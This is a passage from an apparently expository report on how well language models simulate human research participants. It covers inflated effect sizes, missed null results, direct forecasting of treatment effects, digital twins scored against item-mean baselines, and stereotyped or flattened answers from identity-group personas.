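The harm is greater when a researcher uses the simulation to plan a human experiment. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, each of two groups needs about

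$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people, where $d$ is the effect divided by the standard deviation of the answers. When about half of people say yes, that standard deviation is 50 points. Leaflet C's real effect of 4 points gives $d$ = 0.08, so each group needs about 2,450 people. The simulated 8 points gives $d$ = 0.16 and suggests about 610. With groups that small, the chance of detecting the real effect is only about 29 percent, and the researcher would probably conclude that the best leaflet doesn't work.

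Halving every simulated effect would solve the problem in this example. In practice, this works only if simulations inflate effects by about the same factor in new studies as in old ones. The errors have been larger and less regular with later models.

### Effects where people showed none

In many psychology and management experiments, participants read an invented scenario, such as a manager turning down a request, and say how they would react. In *A large-scale replication of scenario-based experiments* (2025), Cui, Li and Zhou repeated many such studies with simulated participants. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on chatbots that conduct interviews, reports that they repeated 154 experiments and that GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. A main effect is the overall difference a treatment makes. An interaction occurs when that difference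 depends on something else, as when a leaflet persuades walkers but has no effect on drivers. The low rate for interactions is a serious weakness because many theories in psychology are about them.

The simulated effects were also consistently larger than the human ones, and were often statistically significant where the human effects were not. A high replication rate can hide this problem because journals mostly publish significant results, so a simulator that produces a significant effect in every study will match most of the literature.

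*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same procedure to much newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It used 15 studies with 45 experimental conditions. These three models and a smaller one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, got the direction right for 79 to 83 percent of 42 effects. At least 14 of a set of 53 comparisons had shown no significant effect in people. The models reproduced only 2 to 5 of these null results, so each model produced at least nine effects that the human studies had not found.

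The models predicted effect sizes much less accurately. Effect size was measured with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average answers in two conditions divided by the spread of answers within them. Psychologists conventionally call a $d$ of 0.8 large. Across 25 effects, the average error was 1.25 to 3.90 for the three newest models and 0.80 for the smaller model.

Ye and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in the simulated answers. Suppose people rate a manager's fairness on a seven-point scale, averaging 4.0 in one condition and 4.5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.25. Then $d$ = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. If simulated participants give the same two averages with a standard deviation of 0.25, $d$ is 0.5/0.25 = 2.0. The simulation predicts the half-point difference exactly, but its effect size is five times too large. Tiny differences will also be statistically significant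 because the simulated answers vary so little. For one pair of conditions, the three newest models produced no variation, so $d$ could not be calculated.

The averages may therefore depend heavily on a few cases where the spread was close to zero. Ye and colleagues also had a reason to show the weaknesses of general-purpose models, since they were presenting their own model, trained on human data. But the models' failure to recognise null results fits what Cui, Li and Zhou had found with older models. A researcher can reduce the distortion from a small spread by reporting the simulated difference in scale points (half a point in this example) and taking the standard deviation from earlier human data.

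### Realistic answers are a poor guide

Nobody knows the true effect in a new experiment before it is run, so a researcher who wants reassurance about a simulation usually checks whether its answers resemble real ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, call this resemblance statistical realism. They tested whether more realistic answers come with more accurate estimates of the effect.

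Li and Ji used a climate experiment that had assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 treatments or to none. For example, some people read about the scientific consensus, and others wrote a letter to a future generation. The three outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a work task through which each person could have up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji put all three on a scale from 0 to 100. They built a persona for each participant from details such as age, politics and household appliances, and ran it on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

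The language models' predictions of a single person's answer were off by 24 to 26 points on average, hardly worse than the 23 to 24 points for two standard regression methods. But the models missed the treatment effects by about 9 points, and the regressions by about 4. Two methods can therefore predict individual answers about equally well even when one has about twice the other's error on treatment effects. The regressions had a large advantage because they were fitted to human answers from every condition, including the treated ones, so their smaller error doesn't prove that they would forecast a new experiment better.

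In the comparison between countries, which doesn't depend on the regressions, realistic answers were a poor guide to accurate effects. The rank correlation between the errors in the answers and the errors in the effects was 0.10, where 1 would mean that both put the countries in the same order. For GPT-4o-mini, three countries were among both the ten with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurate effects, when chance alone would give one or two.

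Li and Ji then chose prompts as a careful user might, by testing several on the control group, where no treatment effect was visible. The most realistic answers came from a prompt that included the real answers of six similar people from the same country. In the full experiment, this prompt made the simulated effects less accurate in eight out of nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Claude 3 Haiku's average error rose from 8 points to 44. Accuracy fell even though the six examples for treated participants came from people who had received the same treatment, and so contained hints about the result.

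Another prompt had the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs, and then to their behaviour. It made the simulated effects more accurate in eight of the nine combinations and reduced the overall error to between 5 and 6 points. Its influence on realism was mixed, so someone choosing prompts by realism would often have rejected it.

Tree planting was the hardest outcome to predict, possibly because the model seems to have predicted people's actions largely from their attitudes. Among real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with the number of trees planted, since people who worry about the climate often do little about it. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, the correlation was 0.39. It rose to 0.75 with the prompt that had the model reason from values, even though that prompt predicted the effects more accurately.

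Li and Ji also rewrote three of the treatments. When they reversed a message's argument, its simulated effects on belief and policy support generally moved in the direction of the new argument. The effects on tree planting also changed, but in no consistent way.

All three models were lightweight versions, several generations old by late 2026, and all the experiments were about climate change. Two further experiments, with 20,785 people in 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent link between realism and accurate effects. Larger models might do better, but a user would have to check them against known experimental effects to find out, because realistic answers don't reliably indicate accurate effects.

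### Asking for the number directly

Language models have quickly become better at forecasting results directly. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast the findings of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4, and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts.

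*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested whether models could predict both the size and the ranking of treatment effects. Models received the public plans for economics studies, most of them randomised experiments, and forecast each effect without internet access. The results had first appeared after each model's training data ended. The main sample contained 1,459 effects from 36 papers. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, 862 effects from 21 papers met this condition.

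GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or 0.8 of a mark on a school test with a standard deviation of 15 marks. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. Compared with always predicting zero, Astra's forecasts reduced the average squared error by 47 percent. Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the studies' samples. Among papers where Vivalt could remove this sampling error, the reduction was 62 percent.

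These forecasts did not double the size of effects, as GPT-4's tended to. For Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the line relating forecasts to results had a slope of 0.86 to 0.90. A slope of 1 would mean that the sizes were right on average, and doubling every effect would give a slope of 0.5. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the result 80 percent of the time. The ranges contained it 75 to 83 percent of the time for every model except the oldest, GPT-5.1.

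The sample probably favours the models. Of the 14,103 original questions, it includes only the 1,459 that Vivalt could match closely to a published result and convert to a common scale. The studies also had unusually detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be better for studies with longer plans. Vivalt compared the models with simple statistical rules, not with experts forecasting the same studies. Progress between recent models was small. On the same 21 papers, the average squared error was 0.030 for GPT-5.1, 0.023 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra.

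The higher accuracy of direct forecasts could come from the models or the subject rather than the method, because Ashokkumar and colleagues simulated survey experiments with GPT-4, while Vivalt had much newer models forecast economics studies. A fair test would use both methods with one model on the same experiments. Some evidence also suggests that simulation brings out knowledge that a direct question misses. According to The Living Library's *automated social science language models as scientist and subjects*, which reposts the abstract of a paper on automated experiments, a model's direct predictions improved greatly when it could use a causal model fitted to simulated data.

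### Leaving the questionnaire behind

In a field experiment, people act in their ordinary lives, often without knowing that they are in a study. *The AI interviewer* describes an early attempt to predict the results of such experiments. A team led by another researcher named Chen reported about 78 percent accuracy over 276 field experiments in economics. Many of Vivalt's questions were also about behaviour, such as what share of a shop's visitors would buy something under a new pricing scheme.

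Simulating the people in a field experiment has worked less well. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) examined two trials, in Sweden and Ghana, that used incentives and nudges to encourage vaccination. The models had extra training on pilot data. When participants' profiles were informative enough, the simulations could rank people by how likely they were to get vaccinated. But the simulated treatment effects largely copied the differences in the pilot. If a small pilot shows an 8-point effect by chance when the true effect is 3 points, simulating thousands of participants will reproduce the 8-point effect and make it look well established.

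GPT-4o reproduced the published Swedish effect, and Qwen3 32B agreed fully with the results in Ghana. These were the most striking successes, but also the two cases in which the models might have seen the published papers. The human estimates were imprecise, so we can't tell from these trials how far a particular simulated effect was from the truth. Ranking participants improved precision slightly, but no more than conventional statistics did with the same information.

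### Groups, and the people in them

Committees and cabinets make many important decisions, but experiments on groups are expensive because dozens of people have to be in the same place or chatroom at once. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate three foreign-policy experiments. In the first, participants chose between a safe and a risky response to an epidemic, with the outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost. In the second, they judged whether a damaging military incident was deliberate. In the third, they evaluated a peace proposal that came from either their own side or the adversary. The human participants had decided alone, in 406 groups of equals, or in 365 groups where a leader decided after hearing from advisers.

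In the simulated groups, a separate copy of the model played each member. The members saw a shared chat, chose in each round whether to speak, and recorded a private decision at the end. For individual decisions, the simulation matched the human experiment in all three tasks on whether there was a significant effect and in which direction. For groups, the direction matched in five of the six comparisons, and both direction and statistical significance matched in four. With so few comparisons, random guessing would get the direction right in at least five about 11 percent of the time. The epidemic problem is also a classic in psychology, so GPT-4o's training data probably included it.

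The simulation could not identify which people were most prone to a bias. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of task and personal characteristic, for example whether the wording of the epidemic problem had a stronger effect on conservatives. The human and simulated results agreed in 91 of them, or 84 percent, but in all 91 neither showed a relationship. Six relationships appeared only in people, eleven only in the simulation, and none in both.

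The second check in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* uses such differences between people to test whether a simulation gets the right result for the right reason. In one of the paper's two human experiments, Americans were told that 79 percent of the public thinks people should try to fight global warming. If the message works by correcting a mistaken belief, it should most affect people whose own guess at that percentage was far too low. A simulation that shifts everyone equally could match the average effect without reproducing how the message works.

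### Changing one mind at a time

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied persuasion in individuals. In the experiment, 391 people in the United Kingdom gave their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, then read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their views again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, simulated each participant from a persona that contained the person's real starting opinion.

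Given that starting point, five of the six models showed no significant lean in the final opinions. Their predictions for individuals were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 of a step on a five-point scale. The simulated participants also changed their opinions too often and by too little. Most averages would not show this. If 20 people in 100 move by two steps and the rest don't move, the average shift is 0.4 of a step. The average is the same if 40 people move by one step, but the campaign has then persuaded twice as many people, each by half as much.

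The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no relationship to the participants' own rankings. The task was hard because people disagreed widely about the comments. But each model tended to favour the same comments whichever persona it was playing.

All six models failed when they had to guess the starting opinions too. They produced too few people with strong views, and the final opinions were then also wrong. Age, education and personality made little difference to accuracy, and barely predicted how the real participants changed their minds. For this kind of experiment, one question about what a person already thinks is more useful than extensive demographic detail.

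Simulations of social media often run for many rounds, each starting with the opinions from the end of the previous one. Pohl and colleagues warn that small errors could build up over these rounds until the simulated population no longer starts with human-like views. They call this simulation drift. Some of these simulations give their participants random opinions at the beginning, so the starting views aren't human-like even in the first round.

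## Can a detailed persona reproduce one particular person?

A persona made of age, gender, party and income fits thousands of people, so a model given only those details cannot tell them apart. Digital twins are an attempt to do better by giving the model much more information about one real person, such as an interview transcript or hundreds of earlier survey answers. In tests so far, the extra information has helped on some kinds of question and hardly at all on others, and the most common way of scoring twins makes this hard to see.

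### Two hours with an interviewer

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The system asked its questions aloud and improvised follow-up questions. Participants also answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

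To simulate a participant, the researchers put the interview transcript in the prompt and asked the model the same questions. In the first version of the work, from 2024, the simulations matched people's General Social Survey answers 85 percent as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is a ratio, not the share of answers that the simulation got right:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of answers the simulation matches}}{\text{share of answers the person repeats}}$$

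Suppose Carla, the shopkeeper, answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. A simulation that matches 68 of her answers scores 68/80, or 85 percent, although it got 32 answers wrong.

Even a simulation given no information about Carla would score far above zero. If 60 of her 80 answers are the most common ones in the sample, a program that always gives the most common answer scores 75 percent. A reader needs that program's score to judge the 85 percent.

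### Five hundred answers and 19 new studies

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, published Twin-2K-500, a public data set for building digital twins. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The last of four survey rounds repeated 88 earlier questions. On questions held back for testing, the twins were 72 percent accurate, which is 88 percent of the participants' own consistency.

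The same twins did much worse in a broader test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) brought back 1,784 of the original participants for 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, fake news and luxury goods. Each person's twin was GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, with that person's earlier answers in the prompt. The researchers registered all 164 outcomes in advance. *Science Advances* has since published the study, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

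| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range. On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means the twin was off by about 1.5 points on average, compared with about 2.2 for random answers. By this measure, a twin given hundreds of answers about a person was not significantly more accurate than one given 14 demographic details.

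The correlation was calculated separately for each outcome and then averaged. It is high when the people who gave higher answers than others also had twins who gave higher answers than other twins. The full record did help here, but 0.197 is still low, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. (The model that knew nothing scored above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

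Twins can be better than demographic personas at putting people in the right order without coming closer to each person's actual answer. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic persona might answer 3 for both. Twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off for each.

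They also describe five ways in which the twins distorted human behaviour:

1. Insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of the model that knew nothing than to those of the real person.
2. Stereotyping. The twins' answers were closer still to those of the demographic personas.
3. Representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
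4. Ideological bias. The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
5. Hyper-rationality. They tended to know the correct answers to factual questions, and failed to show some well-known errors of judgement.

The evidence for the first two is a little weaker than it looks. People's answers contain some randomness that no twin could predict, and two personas run on the same model share most of what produces their answers. So even a good twin's answers might be closer to another persona's than to those of its own human.

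### Predicting the average for everyone

Toubia and colleagues' result makes the twins look good, and Peng and colleagues' result makes the same twins look poor. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain the disagreement by splitting each answer into two parts:

$$z_{pi} = \bar{z}_i + d_{pi}$$

Here $z_{pi}$ is person $p$'s answer to question $i$, $\bar{z}_i$ is the item mean (the average human answer to that question), and $d_{pi}$ is the person's deviation from that mean. Only the deviation distinguishes one person from another, but a prediction can score well without capturing it.

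Suppose three residents rate the statement "The town needs more trees" from 0 to 100, and their average rating is 80. One method predicts 80 for everyone, and the other simulates each resident with their own persona.

| Resident | Real answer | Deviation | Average for everyone | Miss | Simulation | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 70 | −10 | 80 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Marcus | 85 | +5 | 80 | 5 | 75 | 10 |
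| Priya | 85 | +5 | 80 | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Average miss | | | | 6.7 | | 8.3 |

If accuracy is 100 minus the average miss, the simulation scores 91.7. Predicting 80 for everyone scores 93.3 and uses no information about any of the three people, so a high score doesn't show that the simulation has copied them well. The simulation's predicted deviations are 0, −5 and +10. Their correlation with the real ones is 0.19, which squares to 0.036, so the simulation accounts for under 4 percent of the variation between these residents.

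Correlations have the same weakness when calculated across one person's answers to many questions, because almost everybody agrees more with some statements than with others. In the data from the 19 studies, the twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.35 with their own human's answers across questions. Other people's average answers had a higher correlation, 0.42.

Ahn and colleagues found 52 empirical papers in favour of simulated participants. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported how well the item mean, the average answer to each question, would have predicted those answers. Ahn and colleagues therefore made that comparison on four public data sets, using the original researchers' simulations. They calculated each average from other participants only, so that no one's own answer could help predict it.

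| Data set and model | Simulation's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American National Election Studies, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social science experiments, and these figures come from 40 that the model had not trained on. The accuracy measures differ between data sets, so figures can only be compared within a row. In all four rows, the item mean was more accurate than the language model.

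The results on Twin-2K-500 disagree because the studies scored the twins differently. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the original scoring, the twins reached 89.0 percent of the participants' own consistency, close to the published 88. Predicting the average answer to each item for everyone reached 92.6 percent. Peng and colleagues instead calculated a correlation across people for each outcome, which knowing the average answer cannot raise.

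A model can lose to the item mean and still know something about individuals. Like the demographic lookup table in the survey tests, the item mean is calculated from human answers to the question being predicted, while the model loses points whenever it misjudges the average. In the 19 studies, GPT-4.1's averages were off by 8.6 points out of 100. The last column of the table is better evidence of what a model knows about individuals, because it measures only whether the predicted deviations correlate with the real ones.

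By that measure the twins contain some personal information, but not much. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, the 4.4 percent fell to 0.036 percent or less in all 10,000 attempts.

### How much could anyone predict?

A low figure would be excusable if people answered largely at random. To find out, Ahn and colleagues used the Twin-2K-500 participants' two answers to the same 49 questions, given about four weeks apart. Suppose each deviation is a stable part $s$ plus noise $e$ that changes from one occasion to the next:

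$$d_1 = s + e_1, \qquad d_2 = s + e_2$$

If the noise is unrelated to $s$ and to the noise on the other occasion, only $s$ can make the two deviations go together. Their correlation is then the stable share of the variance:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\operatorname{Var}(s) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

The correlation was 0.612, so about 61.2 percent of the variance in deviations is stable and the rest is noise. No method could be expected to explain more than the stable part. The Twin-2K-500 simulations explained 5.3 percent of the variance, about 9 percent of that maximum. Some participants may have repeated answers they remembered, which would make people look more stable than they are and the maximum too high. But the true maximum would have to be far below 61.2 percent for 5.3 percent to be a good result.

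The stable part has two components. Carla may give lower ratings than most people whatever the question, which is a difference in her general level. She may also feel unusually strongly about one subject, such as closing Main Street. The general level accounts for 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points, and the question-specific part accounts for the other 54.8.

The model predicted about a third of the differences between people in general level, but only a tenth of the question-specific differences. People's own earlier answers to the same questions predicted 58 percent of the question-specific differences, so much more of them was predictable than the model captured.

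The question-specific part of a person's answers can include their politics as well as personal quirks. A conservative who supports some policies and opposes others may have an average rating much like everyone else's, so nearly all of that person's politics falls in the question-specific part. A persona that mentions politics should therefore help with policy questions, and it did. On ten questions about the participants' own support for policies, the model recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 percentage points that were stable and question-specific. On 29 questions outside that task, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7.

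The overall figure of a tenth therefore depends on which questions are in the set. These twins would look much better on a survey with only policy questions, and almost useless on one without any.

### Does a richer persona help?

Adding detail to a persona helps, but from a very low baseline. With GPT-4.1 in the 19 studies, the variance explained rose from 0.1 percent with no persona to 2.2 percent with fourteen demographic facts and 4.4 percent with the full record of several hundred answers. The demographic persona thus explained half as much variance as the full record. These figures are for a temperature of zero, where the model nearly always gives its most likely answer.

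Peng and colleagues also tried a summary about a tenth as long as the full record, and it performed very similarly overall. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, which of the two did better depended on the temperature. At the default setting, the summary explained 3.7 percent and the full record 3.1 percent, but at a temperature of zero, the summary explained 2.5 percent and the full record 4.4 percent.

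Changing the model made little difference either. With the full record, GPT-5 explained 2.2 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 2.8 percent and DeepSeek 3.4 percent. All of these models are out of date by December 2026, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were newer than GPT-4.1 and did no better. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers made its answers more varied but did not match them any better to the right people.

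A model may predict a person's deviations poorly because the records lack the necessary information or because the model fails to use it. Both seem to contribute. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to the same records. It explained 9.0 percent of the variance in deviations in the 19 studies and 15.4 percent in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models. So the records contain information that the models did not use, although the regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question.

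But 15.4 percent is only a quarter of the 61.2 percent that is stable. Peng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with another statistical method, which they trained on up to 650 people's answers to each question. The correlation between its predictions and new people's answers stayed below 0.29. The questionnaires behind these personas draw on decades of psychological research, but they leave out most of why people answer a new question differently from one another.

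Earlier work supports this conclusion. According to Ahn and colleagues, Hu and Collier found in 2024 that persona variables explained less than 10 percent of the variance in human answers for many tasks. If a person's details have little to do with their answer, a model can't use those details to predict it, however accurately it simulates the persona.

Extra detail can even make personas less distinct. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, started with personas that gave only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a personal background. The average distance between personas in the internal activity of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by nearly 60 percent, although the researchers had expected each addition to make the personas more distinct.

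They also compared how well different personas predicted customer behavior in several industries. Personas with only an age and gender were 61.8 percent accurate. Detailed customer profiles were 52.7 percent accurate when a program generated them and 50.7 percent accurate when experts wrote them.

This doesn't contradict the gains from the Twin-2K-500 records, which contain real people's answers. A profile of an ideal customer describes an invented person, and much of it may be false of the people whose behaviour the model has to predict. A long profile of this kind can therefore easily be worse than a short, accurate one.

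### What the interviews add

The best evidence for detailed personas comes from the latest version of the interview study. In November 2026, Park and colleagues reported simulating the same 1,052 people again with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than those in the other tests. They also reported how often the most common answer would have been right, a comparison missing from the original 85 percent result.

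| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Demographic personas hardly improved on the most common answer, while the interviews improved on it by ten percentage points. People's own consistency was only 20 points above the most common answer, so the interviews closed half of the gap, and interviews combined with survey answers closed two thirds. Measuring the gap closed is a more informative way to read the original score. A simulation at 85 percent has learned a good deal that the most common answer doesn't contain, but it has not captured 85 percent of a person.

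The combined simulations also passed a test that the Twin-2K-500 twins had failed, by agreeing more often with the real person (73 percent of answers) than with a simulation given no information about that person (64 percent). For demographic personas, the figures were 61 and 75 percent. Twins can therefore be closer to their human than to the model's default, despite the randomness in human answers. The accuracy gap between people with different levels of education also shrank, from 6.9 points with demographics to 2.7 with the combined material.

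The researchers compared every survey question with every interview question and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar, so the simulations weren't simply copying answers to the same questions. The simulations also didn't depend much on a person's way of speaking, since bullet-point summaries of the interviews gave an accuracy of 68.7 percent. Even a random fifth of each transcript gave 67.1 percent.

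Still, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. An interview about someone's life covers many of the topics in the General Social Survey, including work, religion and class. The Twin-2K-500 records were less relevant to many of the questions in the 19 new studies. This difference in relevance probably explains much of why the interviews look so much better. The newer model probably explains less, because the original simulations already scored 85 percent with GPT-4o.

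Interviews didn't improve predictions of behaviour in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on the interviews were off by 0.28 on average, the same error as guessing the sample average for everyone. Demographic personas were off by 0.27, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal what people value but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

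It would be useful to know how much of the question-specific part these simulations recover. The 69.4 percent can't be compared directly with the tenth that Ahn and colleagues found, because the first measures exact matches and the second measures predicted deviations. The necessary data exist, because the participants answered everything twice, and academic researchers can apply for their survey answers and those of the simulations. The interviews remain private, so outsiders can't check how much each transcript revealed. Three members of the team, including Park, co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

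### Questions that suit a twin

Across Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes, the digital twins' answers distinguished between people better on questions about cognitive skills, personality, conflict, helping others and dealing with technology. They did worse on questions where one answer would make a person look good, and on questions that asked people to judge something as positive or negative.

They also did worse on political questions, which seems to conflict with the good results on policy support in Twin-2K-500. Politics may be too broad a category to generalize about. In the election survey, where GPT-3 predicted each answer from a person's other answers, it explained 21 percent of the variance in ideology and 19 percent in party identification, but only 0.05 percent in patriotism. Among Americans, party and ideology predict each other well, so a persona that includes one gives the model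 a strong clue about the other.

Twins are better suited to ranking people than to predicting what a particular person would say. A charity might use them to decide whom to call first about a new campaign, since even a correlation of 0.2 is better than choosing at random, but it would still have to ask Carla to find out whether she would donate. In the 19 studies, the twins ranked people about as well as a statistical model trained on roughly 180 participants' answers to the same question, without using any of those answers.

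## Why are simulated people too alike and too stereotyped?

Digital twins gave more uniform answers than the people they copied, while the simulated groups in Pew's surveys differed too much from each other. Both can happen because the spread of answers in a population comes partly from differences among members of the same group, which simulations tend to understate, and partly from differences between the groups' averages, which they tend to exaggerate.

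### Variation within groups and between them

Suppose a town has equal numbers of older and younger residents, who rate the closure of Main Street from 0 to 100. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) splits exactly:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within groups} + \text{variance of the group averages}$$

| | Real residents | Simulated residents |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 45 and 55 | 35 and 65 |
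| Standard deviation within each group | 25 | 10 |
| Variance within groups | 25² = 625 | 10² = 100 |
| Variance of the group averages | 5² = 25 | 15² = 225 |
| Total variance | 650 | 325 |
| Total standard deviation | 25.5 | 18.0 |

The total spread falls from 25.5 in the real ratings to 18 in the simulated ones, even though the gap between the groups triples from 10 points to 30. Age accounts for 4 percent of the variance in the real ratings and 69 percent in the simulated ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen younger resident rates the closure higher than a randomly chosen older one 61 percent of the time in reality and 98 percent in the simulation.

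A researcher who noticed only that the overall spread was too narrow might stretch all the simulated ratings away from 50 until their standard deviation reached 25.5. That would widen the gap between the groups to 42 points.

Anthis and colleagues describe this pattern as high diversity across groups and low diversity within them. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found low diversity within groups when GPT-4 and Llama models simulated American voters' views on abortion and immigration. Even when a model gave a subgroup's majority answer, it often gave that answer far more consistently than real members did.

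### Leaning towards the likeliest answer

A model that favours the most likely answer for each persona can make simulated people both too alike and too stereotyped. Suppose 45 percent of older residents and 55 percent of younger ones support the closure. A temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales the probability of each answer, so support becomes about 40 and 60 percent and the gap doubles. If the model always gives the most likely answer, support becomes 0 and 100 percent, so all residents agree with their own group and disagree with the other.

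The same tendency understates real differences between groups that lean the same way. Squaring the odds turns 80 and 90 percent support into 94 and 99 percent, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 5.

da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, found uniform answers without exaggerated groups. They had a small vision model, Qwen3-VL 8B, judge the mood of 50 city photographs as 24 personas, with 50 copies of each. In the median case, 98 percent of a persona's copies agreed about a photograph. Gender had no measurable effect on the judgements and politics almost none, perhaps because the photograph mattered much more than the persona. The temperature was 0.1, though, which makes near-unanimity likely in any simulation.

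Favouring the most likely answer can't explain every error. Nearly all of Pew's simulated Hispanic adults expected to follow the World Cup, but fewer than half of the real ones did. On a yes-or-no question, favouring the most likely answer makes the minority view rarer, so it is unlikely to have caused this error. The model's estimate of the group's interest was probably wrong to begin with.

### Text about a group, or by its members?

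Models may pick up wrong ideas about a group because much of the text mentioning it comes from outsiders. People rarely state their race or eyesight when they write about something else. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether models imitate outsiders' descriptions. Its series of studies recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers collected 100 answers of each kind per group and compared them with answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two 7-billion-parameter models, all run in mid-2023.

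One question asked what it is like to have a particular identity in American society. Six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The simulated answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border.

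The result for white people fits the explanation well, because white Americans seldom write about being white, while other people do write about it. But nobody traced these answers to the training text. The effect also depended on the question. For political opinions, white personas matched the imitations in only 15 of 48 comparisons, and there was no clear effect when participants judged whether a message was offensive.

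The simulated answers also varied less than people's for nearly every model, identity and measure. Wang and colleagues call this flattening. When they sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. The models' non-binary personas often complained that people ignored their pronouns. Real participants gave more complicated accounts, and one used both "he" and "they".

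If labels work poorly because people rarely mention their own group when they write, names typical of the group should work better, because people's names do appear beside their writing. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. This often brought the answers of simulated Black men and women closer to those of real ones, but it did not close the gap, and there were exceptions, such as Black men simulated with Llama 2. Names helped less for simulated white people. Names also can't replace every label, since no name indicates impaired vision. A model may also have learned unwanted associations with the names themselves. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which Americans associated typically Black names with lower social status and criminal records.

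### When one trait takes over

A persona can also go wrong by making a single trait the subject of every answer. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call the result a caricature and measure it in two steps. They first generate 100 answers from the persona and 100 from an unspecified "person" on the same topic, then train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it can't, the persona has made no difference, so there is no caricature.

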